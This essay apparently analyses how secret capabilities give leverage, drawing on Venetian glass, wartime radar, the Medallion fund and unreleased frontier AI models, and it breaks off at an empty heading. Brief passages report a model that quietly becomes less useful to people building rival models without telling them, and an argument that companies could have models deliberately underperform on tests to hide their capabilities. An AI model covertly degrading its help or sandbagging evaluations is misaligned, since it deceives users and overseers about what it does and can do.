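# General-purpose AI capability and single-domain secret technologies as sources of leverage

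## How a secret capability becomes leverage

A secret capability is something that one person or organisation can do and its rivals cannot, because the holder does not share the method or the tool. Some secrets are single-domain, meaning undisclosed knowledge or technology with a direct use in only one field. A workshop that alone can make clear glass can charge more for goblets and mirrors, but the recipe is no help in banking or in war. Wartime radar and private trading signals are also single-domain secrets. By contrast, a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) model that only one company can run has a general-purpose capability. The company's staff can use it to write software, analyse a market, look for weaknesses in a computer network and prepare for a negotiation, without rebuilding it for each job.

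Holding a secret and profiting from it are different things, and many holders have managed only the holding. The steps in between need names.

- An arena is a field of competition in which someone can win an advantage. Luxury glass is one arena, and cyber operations (breaking into computer networks or defending them) are another.
- An edge is how much better the holder of a secret performs in an arena than the best rival without it. If clear glass sells for twice the price of the next-best glass, that difference is the workshop's edge.
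- Leverage is the ability to obtain money, compliance or position from others because of an edge. A buyer who can get clear glass nowhere else will pay in advance if the workshop insists.
- An insider is a company, executive or employee with access to an AI system that outsiders lack. An engineer who works today with a model that the public will get in spring is an insider.
- A complement is something else that the holder needs before an edge yields a result, such as capital, data, factories or legal permission. A better battery design earns nothing until somebody with a factory builds the battery.
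- Conversion means turning an edge in one arena into resources or position in another. A glassmaker who spends the profits on a merchant fleet has converted an edge in glass into a position in shipping.
- A countermeasure is a rival's response that cancels an edge without copying the secret. A software company that repairs a flaw before an intruder exploits it has taken one, even if it knows nothing about the intruder's tools.
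- An exclusivity window is the time between the first use of a capability and the date when rivals have its equal or a countermeasure. If a company puts a model to work in January and a competitor matches it in June, the window is five months.

David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes petrochemical firms that license their processes to other companies but keep the catalyst secret. A licensee can analyse the physical structure that makes the catalyst work but cannot deduce from it how to produce the catalyst. Its plant therefore depends on one supplier, and a licensee that breaks the contract may lose the catalyst and have to close the plant. The secret thus helps the supplier enforce the contract as well as earn fees.

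### Four questions about any secret

The leverage a secret capability gives its holder depends on how large an advantage it provides, how long it stays exclusive, what complements it needs, and what the holder can convert the proceeds into.

A company's edge is measured against its best rival, so a company that doubles its own performance gains no edge if its competitors have doubled theirs. Market success does not prove that a company had a technical edge. IBM's 1981 personal computer succeeded without a technical secret. Teece points out that neither its architecture nor its components were advanced for their time, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of the machines by the end of 1984.

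How long an edge stays exclusive depends largely on how easily others can copy it. Teece separates codified knowledge, which people can write down and therefore steal, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by demonstration. He contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which is easy to protect, with the simplex algorithm (a mathematical procedure for finding the best allocation of resources), which is almost impossible to protect. Secrecy also works only where a firm can sell its product without revealing the technology behind it. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was first with cola in a can and first with diet cola, but anyone could see both ideas on the shelf, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. EMI, the British electronics firm that developed the CAT scanner, kept its lead longer. It brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six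 years and left the business within eight.

Complements differ in how much they make the holder depend on other people. Some are what Teece calls generic. A factory for running shoes can make almost anyone's shoes, so the owner of a new design can hire one. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and the shops were of little use without the engine. An innovator who needs specialised assets has to build them, buy them or share the gains with whoever owns them. Borrowed money is close to generic for an AI company, but the company cannot rent or make a regulator's permission to sell a new drug.

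As for the proceeds, money converts into almost anything. The gratitude of a single customer, or a reputation among mathematicians, converts into much less.

The four answers combine roughly by multiplication. Let E be the extra gain per month that the edge would bring with every complement in place, T the length of the window in months, C the share of that gain which the available complements allow, and V the share of the proceeds that the holder can turn to the purpose in hand. Then leverage L is approximately

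L ≈ E × T × C × V

As an invented example, suppose an edge is worth $10 million a month for a six-month window, and its holder has half the necessary complements and can use 80 percent of the proceeds. The leverage is then 10 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or $24 million. Halving the window halves the result. The factors are multiplied because even a very large edge cannot make up for a factor that is zero: a company with a brilliant design but no factory earns nothing, and a trader whose winnings a court confiscates has nothing to spend. Moderate weaknesses also compound, so a holder who does half as well as another on all four factors has a sixteenth of the leverage.

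The formula is a rule of thumb, and its factors are not independent. Strong protection against imitation gives the holder time to acquire complements, as Teece argues, so a long T can raise a low C. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, likewise treat the interaction between protection and specialised complements as critical to what an innovator earns. Raising one factor can also lower another. Every use of a secret gives rivals something to observe, so a holder who uses it heavily may shorten the time before they catch up. A zero may also be temporary, since the workshop without a furnace can build one if the recipe stays secret long enough.

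### Frontier models and internal models

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on text, computer code and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer keeps the file private, customers can only send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer sets the terms and can withdraw access. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. An internal model is one that its developer uses but does not offer to the public.

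Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems that only the organisation that developed them can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that staff use for work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The second definition suits an auditor who wants to know which systems help train the next one. For leverage, exclusivity is what matters, because a developer gains no advantage over rivals from a tool they can rent.

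*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a developer's exclusive use of a model may last a few months or the model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, and Pistillo finds signs of internal use before release for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Some of this delay is ordinary product development. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models behind all the major chatbots spend months inside the company for safety testing, evaluation and refinement. Staff also learn what a model can do by using it for their own work. Developers have a commercial motive to delay release too, because a model that speeds up their research would do the same for a competitor who bought access.

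Many people in the field expect the last motive to grow stronger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20 percent expected public release. One participant described a middle course in which the company never sells its largest model, but uses it to train cheaper ones (a technique known as distillation) and sells those. Twenty opinions are weak evidence about the future, but companies already face this choice. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside were debating whether to reserve future frontier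 models for internal use. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. She does not quantify "far more powerful", and outsiders cannot measure it.

### Why the public version may do less

A released model may also differ from the internal one because the developer has restricted it. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, and they may limit access to certain functions. For research, they keep what Stix and colleagues call helpful-only models, which comply with whatever a user asks. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how small groups might seize power, employees usually get a helpful-only version with few guardrails, and the public gets a more restricted one some months later. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, which creates pressure to weaken the safeguards for internal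 work. They call their comparison of internal and released models speculative, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal systems.

In one public example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 is for general use, but a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers in its place on some sensitive topics. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* lists the sensitive topics as biology, chemistry and cyber security. It also reports that when Fable 5 detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model, it becomes less useful to that person without telling them. The later 5.1 versions keep the same two levels of safeguard,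 according to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*.

One person can therefore have an edge over another even when both use the same underlying model. The edge is confined to the restricted subjects, so a paying customer with an ordinary request is at no disadvantage. But those subjects include cyber security and building frontier models, where a developer has opponents or rivals.

### General-purpose technologies

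Economists have studied broad technologies for decades, and their findings are less favorable to the pioneer than one might expect. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three features, which Teece (2018) restates in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*. Many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions easier in the sectors that use it. Examples in the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet. A large effect on the economy is not enough to qualify. Teece doubts that container shipping does, because the container itself has improved little, even though it transformed trade. In 2018 he placed AI one rank lower, among "enabling technologies", but said it might move up.

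Recognizing a general-purpose technology usually takes a decade or more. The laser had no obvious application when it appeared around 1960, but lasers now scan supermarket barcodes and guide weapons. The gains can be enormous. Teece cites an estimate that railways saved Britain between 7 and 11 percent of its national income in 1865. But he writes that pioneers can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value" because so much of the benefit spills over to other firms.

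The holder of a private AI model will not necessarily do as badly as earlier pioneers, who lost gains to their customers. The economists' first criterion for a general-purpose technology is wide use across the economy, which a model cannot have while it is secret. With only one user, it has at most the potential to become a general-purpose technology. The holder could try to keep the gains by applying the model itself in many areas, but it would then need the complements for each one.

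### Secret capability and secret information

A secret capability is one that only its holders can use. Secret information about a capability is undisclosed knowledge of its existence, how good it is or when it will go on sale. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other.

Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. After that, the public knew about the model but still could not use it. In 2022, Anthropic had a model that the public neither knew about nor could use. Stix and colleagues cite an employee's later statement that in May of that year the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November. Someone can also have private knowledge of a model without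 being able to use it. An accountant at an AI company might have no login for a new model but have seen its test scores and launch date, which a share trader might pay for.

The two kinds of secrecy affect leverage differently. Rivals do not prepare countermeasures against a capability they have never heard of, so hiding its existence tends to lengthen the holder's window of advantage. But a holder who wants compliance generally has to tell people what it can do, as the catalyst maker does. Forethought, which worries about undisclosed capabilities, argues that company leaders could hide how capable their models are, even by instructing a model to do badly in tests. It noted in April 2025 that no rule required developers to publish the capabilities of internal models.

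Rules have since appeared, but they leave gaps in disclosure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither it nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. They propose disclosing test scores, the share of computing used for internal models, and a broad account of where those models outperform the public ones. They concede that such details could alert competitors to a new training run and push them to go faster, so they would send the more sensitive figures only to regulators and trusted auditors. This disclosure would reveal some information about the secret capability, but the developer would still have the capability itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a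 circular problem for regulators, who need to know which internal systems exist before they can oversee them, but need oversight to compel a company to tell them. An outsider estimating a developer's edge can treat its public models' scores as the minimum it can do, but otherwise depends on company announcements and staff leaks.

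## How glassmaking, radar and trading signals gave an edge in one arena

Venetian glass, microwave radar and the trading methods of the Medallion hedge fund were all single-domain secrets, and each put its holders well ahead of their rivals. The advantages lasted very different lengths of time. Venice led Europe in clear glass for about two centuries, until craftsmen emigrated and foreigners invented cheaper kinds. German engineers had a detector for microwave radar within months of its first use against submarines. Medallion had no losing year, before fees, in its first 31 years of trading.

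### Venetian glass

In 1291 Venice's Great Council ordered the city's glassworkers to move to the nearby island of Murano. According to Cambridge University Press (2012), the move was for safety, because furnaces were a serious fire hazard in a city of timber buildings. The glass that made Murano famous came some 160 years later, so the Council cannot have been protecting the recipe for it. But glassworkers were easier to watch on one island, and the Courtauld's *From Venice to London* describes how the Republic guarded its technology by restricting their movements.

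Murano's glassmakers had an edge because their glass was clearer. Ordinary glass had a green or yellow tint from iron in the raw materials. Around 1450 a Murano master, Angelo Barovier, began making a much clearer glass, cristallo, which people compared to rock crystal. Glassmakers melted crushed quartz with the ash of seashore plants, which lowers the melting point. Verità explains in *Venetian innovations in glassmaking and their influence on the European glass history* that Barovier's innovation was to purify the ash. He ground and sieved it, dissolved it in boiling water, filtered out the insoluble iron and dried the solution to recover the salt. On its own, this step would have ruined the glass, because it also removed calcium and magnesium compounds that keep the surface from turning opaque. Surviving pieces are still clear, so the Muranese must have found a remedy. A foreign rival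 who learned only the purification step would have made glass that soon turned cloudy.

The recipe also needed materials and skills that were hard to find elsewhere. The best ash came from Syria and Egypt at great expense, and the Venetian government protected the trade. The quartz was pebbles from the Ticino and Adige rivers. Francesca Trivellato, in a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), puts the silica content of the ground pebbles at up to 98 percent and counts 24 active furnaces on Murano in 1592, which consumed about 572 tons of ash a year. The materials and skills were specialised complements in Teece's sense, so an imitator had to replace them as well as learn the recipe.

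Venice treated the secrets of glassmaking as a state affair and severely punished anyone who took skills or raw materials abroad, though Trivellato adds that people often broke the rules. The guild's statutes revealed little about technique. The first set, from 1271, had only three technical rules: no more than three openings per furnace, beech or alder for fuel, and no fern ash. Within Murano, secrecy was weak. The furnaces stood along one street, where news of a technique spread quickly, and within a few decades most producers knew how to make cristallo. Families included recipe books in dowries, and rival workshops sometimes stole them. The island as a whole therefore had an edge, but individual workshops gained little lasting advantage over each other. Historians still debate how secretive the industry was. Scuro, in *Shaping Identity through Glass in Renaissance Venice*, stresses that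 glassmakers moved into the city as well as out of it.

The glassmakers who left Venice went first to Antwerp, and some had reached London by the 1570s. Venice's Museo Correr notes that emigration grew after the 16th century despite the laws against it. In 1612 a Florentine printer published the first printed book on glassmaking, which drew heavily on Venetian practice and was later translated into English, German, French and Spanish. Venice still kept its lead for another two generations, which suggests that written recipes and a few emigrant masters were not enough to match it. Different kinds of glass finally ended the lead. In 1676, by Trivellato's dating, an English maker patented a lead crystal and Johann Kunckel produced a potash crystal in Bohemia. Both could compete with cristallo on quality and used cheaper raw materials. Venice's edge had lasted roughly 225 years, from about 1450.

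### How France got Venetian mirrors

Mirrors were a separate Venetian speciality, and France set out to acquire the craft by hiring people who knew it. According to Zecchin's *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia*, the hiring began after three Murano glassmakers and some companions beat up a priest in June 1665. Fearing arrest, they accepted an offer from Marco Bormioli, who was on the island recruiting for Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister. From that August, about ten Muranese taught the French to make mirrors. Zecchin writes that they did not want to teach the craft but gave away their secrets when drunk.

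The arrangement lasted almost three years. After one of the group died, the others became frightened and agreed to come home in return for immunity, travel expenses and permission to open a factory with money from the mirror makers' guild. The money never came, and the three men started their business anyway but could not keep it going. In 1670 they tried to return to France, but Colbert did not want them.

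The Venetian glassmakers had leverage because they knew something the French did not. In 1665 a French minister was willing to recruit them even though they were running from the law, and a few years later Venice was willing to pardon them. By 1670, however, they had taught the French what they knew. Insiders who sell a secret often have this problem, because the buyer needs them less after each lesson. The glassmakers might have done better by working for a long time and teaching as little as possible, which they apparently tried to do at times.

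Venetian craftsmen blew glass into cylinders and stretched it by hand into rectangles. In 1688 French makers patented a better process, pouring molten glass onto a large surface and then polishing it. According to Trivellato, casting produced much larger plates, halved the production time and let unskilled workers replace skilled ones. Venice had 237 master mirror makers in 1603 and 809 in 1672, after which French competition began to hurt them. Counting from 1570, when the mirror makers formed their own guild, the Venetian edge lasted 95 years until the first lessons in France and 118 until the French had a superior process. The edge probably began earlier, since a guild usually forms after a trade exists.

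Murano did not adopt casting until the middle of the 19th century. Master glassblowers were influential enough to get imported mirrors banned, and no merchant wanted to pay for a large new factory to compete with the French abroad. Producers moved instead into small mirrors and beads, which needed less capital. This worked well enough that by the second half of the 18th century Murano was making about twice as much glass as it had two centuries earlier, although it was no longer the only place that could make the finest kind.

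Glass brought Venice money and gave some glassmakers social standing. The city granted them privileges, and Scuro traces how one family, the Bortolussi, tried to gain the rank of Venetian "cittadini originari".

### The cavity magnetron

Radar operators find distant objects by sending out radio pulses and detecting the echoes. Britain and Germany both had working radar when the Second World War began, so radar itself was no secret between them. Early sets used wavelengths of a metre or more. A wavelength of about 10 centimetres gives a sharper picture with an aerial small enough for an aircraft, but engineers lacked a powerful enough source of such short waves.

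John Randall and Harry Boot, at Birmingham University, built a cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollow chambers whose dimensions set the wavelength. The IET, a British engineering institution, records that the first device produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres on 21 February 1940, enough to light a neon lamp. It was still a laboratory apparatus with a permanent vacuum pump. Engineers at GEC's laboratories in Wembley turned it into a sealed, high-power valve with a permanent magnet and tested their prototype on 29 June, 129 days after Randall and Boot's first success.

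Britain had the secret of the magnetron but could not make enough use of it because other war production already filled its factories. In September 1940 the Tizard Mission, a scientific delegation led by Henry Tizard, took a magnetron and other military secrets to the United States to secure American help and industrial capacity. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) quotes James Baxter, the official American historian of wartime science, who called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* reports that Bell made its first 30 magnetrons that October and that American factories had made well over a million by the end of the war. Brittain (1985) puts US wartime spending on radar at more than $2 billion and counts over 100 radar systems that used magnetrons.

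Under the rule of thumb for leverage, Britain gave up exclusivity by sharing the magnetron with the United States, a friendly country, to raise C, the share of the possible gain that the magnetron's complements allowed. This did not reduce Britain's lead over Germany as long as the Americans kept the secret, but Britain could no longer use the magnetron to bargain with the United States. The deal made sense because the war with Germany was the arena that mattered. The same exchange would have been much riskier for a company in a commercial race with a larger manufacturer.

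### Submarines and the German detector

The fight against German submarines shows how much an opponent's countermeasures can reduce the value of a secret. U-boats spent much of their time on the surface, especially at night, and British aircraft hunted them using radar with a wavelength of 1.5 metres. In 1942 the German navy began fitting U-boats with Metox, a passive receiver that picked up the radar signals and gave crews time to dive. This cancelled much of the radar's value, even though the U-boats had no such radar themselves.

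Metox, the U-boats' radar warning receiver, could not detect centimetric radar. In the spring of 1943, ASV Mark III, a magnetron-based centimetric set, became the main radar of the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, and U-boat crews again had no warning from their receivers. Germany lost about 40 U-boats that May, far more than it could sustain. Long-range aircraft, better escorts and codebreaking also contributed, and nobody can assign an exact share to radar.

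By then the Germans already had a magnetron. On the night of 2 February 1943, a British bomber carrying H2S, a magnetron radar for mapping the ground, crashed near Rotterdam. The electronics firm Telefunken received orders to examine the wreckage and build six replicas. The study led to Naxos, a receiver for centimetric signals, which entered service in September 1943. Coastal Command's advantage over the U-boats' receivers therefore lasted about six months, all of it after German engineers had got hold of the radar.

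Germany took much longer to copy the radar than to detect it. Telefunken introduced a magnetron radar for night fighters in April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 sets saw service. Germany had a working sample but lacked the time and factories to use the magnetron on the British or American scale. It also used Naxos to attack, fitting one version to night fighters so that pilots could home in on a bomber while its magnetron-based H2S radar was transmitting.

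### Medallion's record

Medallion is the main fund of Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician James Simons founded. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that, before fees, the fund's returns averaged 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018, with no negative years. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor who wrote a short paper on the fund's record, said he had never seen anything like it in the thousands of papers he had read on investment performance. The figures became public in a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, so they rest largely on his reporting.

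The edge on each trade was tiny. Econlib's *Wall Street Mysteries* cites statisticians who described the fund's bets as working between 50 and 51 percent of the time, after transaction costs. Such a small edge can still produce reliable profits if the trader makes enough bets. Suppose a trader wins or loses $1 on each bet and wins 50.5 percent of them. The average gain is one cent per bet. Over N independent bets, the expected profit is 0.01 × N dollars, and luck typically shifts the result by about √N dollars in either direction. After 100 bets, the trader expects to be ahead by $1, give or take $10, and has almost an even chance of being behind. After a million bets, the expected profit is $10,000, give or take $1,000, and a loss is practically impossible. Real trades differ in size and often win or lose together, so profits are less certain than in this example, but the principle holds.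 The method needs an enormous number of trades, and therefore fast computers, clean data and cheap access to the market.

It also stops working above a certain size. At 60 percent a year, $100 million would grow in 31 years to more than $200 trillion, which exceeds the value of all the world's listed shares in 2018. No fund could have reinvested all its profits at that rate. The limit comes from the trader's own effect on prices, since buying a cheap share makes it less cheap. If S is the amount traded, g the expected gain per dollar and k the amount by which each extra dollar worsens the price, then

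profit = S × (g − k × S)

Profit is largest when the order size S equals g / 2k, where g is the percentage mispricing and k is the percentage price rise per dollar bought. As an invented example, suppose a share is 0.5 percent too cheap and every $10 million of buying raises the buyer's average price by 0.1 percent. An order of $10 million earns $40,000, one of $25 million earns $62,500, and one of $50 million earns nothing.

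Renaissance behaved as though it faced such a limit. It closed Medallion to outside investors, in 1993 or 2003 according to The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, and in later years kept the fund to roughly $10 billion. A firm with unlimited opportunities would have taken more money and charged fees on it. Renaissance's larger funds for outsiders did less well. In 2016 Medallion gained 25 percent after fees, against 21.5 percent for the firm's Institutional Equities fund and 10.7 percent for its Institutional Diversified Alpha fund, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). The gap widened in early 2020. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020) found the three outside funds down between 7 and 9 percent by 17 April, about 17 to 19 percentage points behind Medallion. This evidence is indirect, because the funds also follow different strategies,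 but it suggests that Renaissance could not repeat its best results with much larger sums.

### What happens to trading signals after publication

Traders who find the same market pattern compete its profits away, so the secret that lasted through Medallion's 31-year run was probably the firm's ability to find new patterns rather than any single pattern.

Outsiders can study how signals published by academics fade, though they cannot do the same for Medallion's. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that earlier researchers had found to predict which shares would do well. Compared with the years the original researchers had studied, portfolios built on these variables returned on average 26 percent less in the later years before publication and 58 percent less after publication. A signal that earned 10 percent a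 year in the original data would thus have earned 7.4 percent a year from then until publication and 4.2 percent afterwards.

The decline could reflect luck in the original results, which would not be expected to continue, or trading by investors who had learned of the signals. Since nobody had yet read about the signals in the middle period, McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as the most that luck could account for. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to informed investors' trading. Returns fell more for signals that had originally earned more. They stayed higher for portfolios of shares that were risky or hard to trade, which is consistent with competitors avoiding opportunities that are costly to exploit.

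On average, publication reduced a signal's return by about a third of its original level, and two fifths of the original return remained. Signals lost their value more slowly than the example of secret weapons might suggest, but rivals who read the paper can trade on the signal themselves and have no reason to share the remaining return with its discoverer.

### What trading profits could buy

According to the CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020), Simons devoted his fortune to autism research, mathematics teaching in public schools and questions about the origins of life and the universe, all of which are unrelated to share prices.

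Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who became co-chief executive of Renaissance, gave more than $20 million to Republican candidates and groups in the 2016 US election cycle. His largest gifts, totaling $13.5 million, went to a group that supported Ted Cruz for the Republican nomination. After Cruz lost, Mercer and his family backed Donald Trump. Mercer also invested in Breitbart News, a right-wing website, and in Cambridge Analytica, a political data company.

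Mercer's skill at finding patterns in prices gave him no special ability to win votes, and another donor with $20 million could have bought the same advertising. The sum was about 0.3 percent of the roughly $6.5 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on that year's federal elections. It may have had more effect than its share of spending, since early money can keep a candidate or a website going when other donors hesitate. But the donations also attracted attention, and in November 2017, after public criticism of his politics, Mercer announced that he would step down as co-chief executive.

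### When to use a secret

The windows of advantage differed by a factor of several hundred.

| Secret | Start of advantage | What ended or reduced it | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristallo glass | About 1450 | Cheaper English and Bohemian crystal, 1676 | 225 years |
| Venetian mirrors | 1570 or earlier | Lessons in France, 1665; cast plate glass, 1688 | 95 to 118 years |
| Centimetric radar against U-boats | Spring 1943 | Naxos receiver, September 1943 | 6 months |
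| Medallion's trading methods | 1988 | Nothing by the end of 2018 | At least 31 years |

An advantage can be large even if it is brief. Six months of surprise in the Atlantic in 1943 may have been worth more to Britain than any decade of mirror sales was to Venice. If using a secret once will expose it, much depends on when the holder uses it.

British and German scientists both faced this problem with chaff, strips of metal foil that aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Each side had the idea by 1942 but held it back, because a single raid would scatter samples across the enemy's countryside and anyone who picked one up could make more. Britain waited more than a year, then first dropped chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. By then its bomber force was far larger than Germany's, and it had more to gain if both sides lost the use of radar. The German air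 force used its version over England within a few months.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats such cases as one general problem. A cracked code, a spy, a double agent or a new weapon can each produce a surprise, but usually only at the risk of revealing itself. Axelrod built a model of a rational actor who must decide whether to risk the resource now or keep it for a potentially more important event. A simplified version needs only one inequality. Let s be the gain from using the secret this month, and V the value of still having it next month. Let r be the chance that it survives the month unused, and q the chance that it survives being used. Using the secret is worth s + q × V and waiting is worth r × V, so the holder should act only when

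s > (r − q) × V

Suppose a secret would gain its holder $1 million in an ordinary month and $20 million in an exceptional one, and one month in ten is exceptional. Any use reveals the secret, and an unused secret has a 95 percent chance of lasting another month. A holder who uses it at the first opportunity can expect $2.9 million. One who waits for an exceptional month can expect about $13.8 million, even with the risk that the secret leaks first. If rivals are close behind and the secret has only a 30 percent chance of lasting each month, waiting is worth about $2.7 million, so the holder should use it immediately.

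A single trade reveals very little about the signal behind it, which puts trading signals at the opposite extreme from chaff. If the secret in the example had a 94 percent chance of surviving each month it was used and a 95 percent chance of surviving each month it was not, using it every month would be worth about $48 million, compared with about $39 million for using it only in exceptional months. This helps explain why Medallion could trade constantly while two air forces kept chaff in storage after it was ready to use.

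The magnetron was an intermediate case. British officials argued over whether to fly it over Germany, since its solid copper block was likely to survive a crash. They went ahead at the end of January 1943 and lost a set within days. The decision was less careless than it may look, because a German detector took another seven months and the capture did not end the advantage immediately.

Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. An opponent that saves its surprises for important occasions will look predictable the rest of the time, so a long uneventful record is weak evidence that it has nothing in reserve. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception.

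### How narrow these secrets were

The magnetron fits the label "single-domain" less well than the glass recipe does. Its main wartime use was in radar, but radar helped crews bomb cities, hunt submarines and intercept aircraft, and Imperial War Museums notes that the magnetron was also used in communication devices. Engineers did not have to start again for each task. ASV Mark III, a radar for hunting submarines, was only a slightly modified version of the bombing radar H2S. If those military tasks count as separate arenas, the magnetron could be called a modest general-purpose device, though it had far fewer uses than electricity.

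Medallion's methods had narrower uses, but the profits could be used in more arenas, though only slowly. The fund began trading in 1988, and Mercer spent more than $20 million in an election 28 years later. Part of that delay was personal choice, but a trading fortune has to accumulate before its owner can spend it. Mercer also still had to hire people who already knew how to run campaigns.

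## Whether one AI system can lead in every arena at once

Clear glass gave Murano an edge only in glass. A private AI model could give its holder an edge in many arenas, but only if a model that is ahead overall is also ahead in each of them. Test scores support the weaker claim that a model far ahead of its rivals overall will probably lead on nearly all tests, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But the leading models of late 2026 were close together, and different ones led on different tests.

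### The general factor in test scores

AI researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. They borrow a method from psychology to find out whether benchmarks measure one ability or many. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this pattern.

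The method starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher rescales the columns to the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between every pair. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first component. If this component captures most of the variation in the table, a single number per model describes the models well, and researchers call the component a general factor.

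When K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. That share would be 8 percent if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81 percent if every pair had a correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share, 75 percent, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

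*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a much larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though public scores filled only 23 percent of it. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first component. Using two underlying factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores they had hidden from the table, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI found a smaller general component, which accounts for about half of the variation in scores. That share depends on which models and tests are included, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise but had a recognisable pattern, with positive weights for tests of office work and computer use and negative weights for tests of video understanding and very hard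 mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure a separate ability, and found that they did not under a rule fixed before the analysis. The average of the other benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variation in these scores, and using three factors instead raised that only to 81 percent.

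### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch turns the general factor into a score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, and few models have taken them all. Epoch links the tests through the models that have taken several of them, much as an examiner could compare two exams if some students had sat both. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

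where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would then score 50 percent and one with 160 would score 73 percent. Epoch estimates all the values together from the scores, so nobody sets the difficulty of a test by hand.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score.

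The index also has versions for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and steepness but recalculate a model's capability from its scores in one field, such as mathematics. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well at mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found that most generations of Claude were better at software than their overall score predicted, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

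Other developers' models are stronger in some areas than others, too. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared coding and science scores for 34 models from 10 developers and found a correlation of 0.72. But the slope was five times as steep for Google's models as for DeepSeek's.

### Why a general factor does not pick a winner

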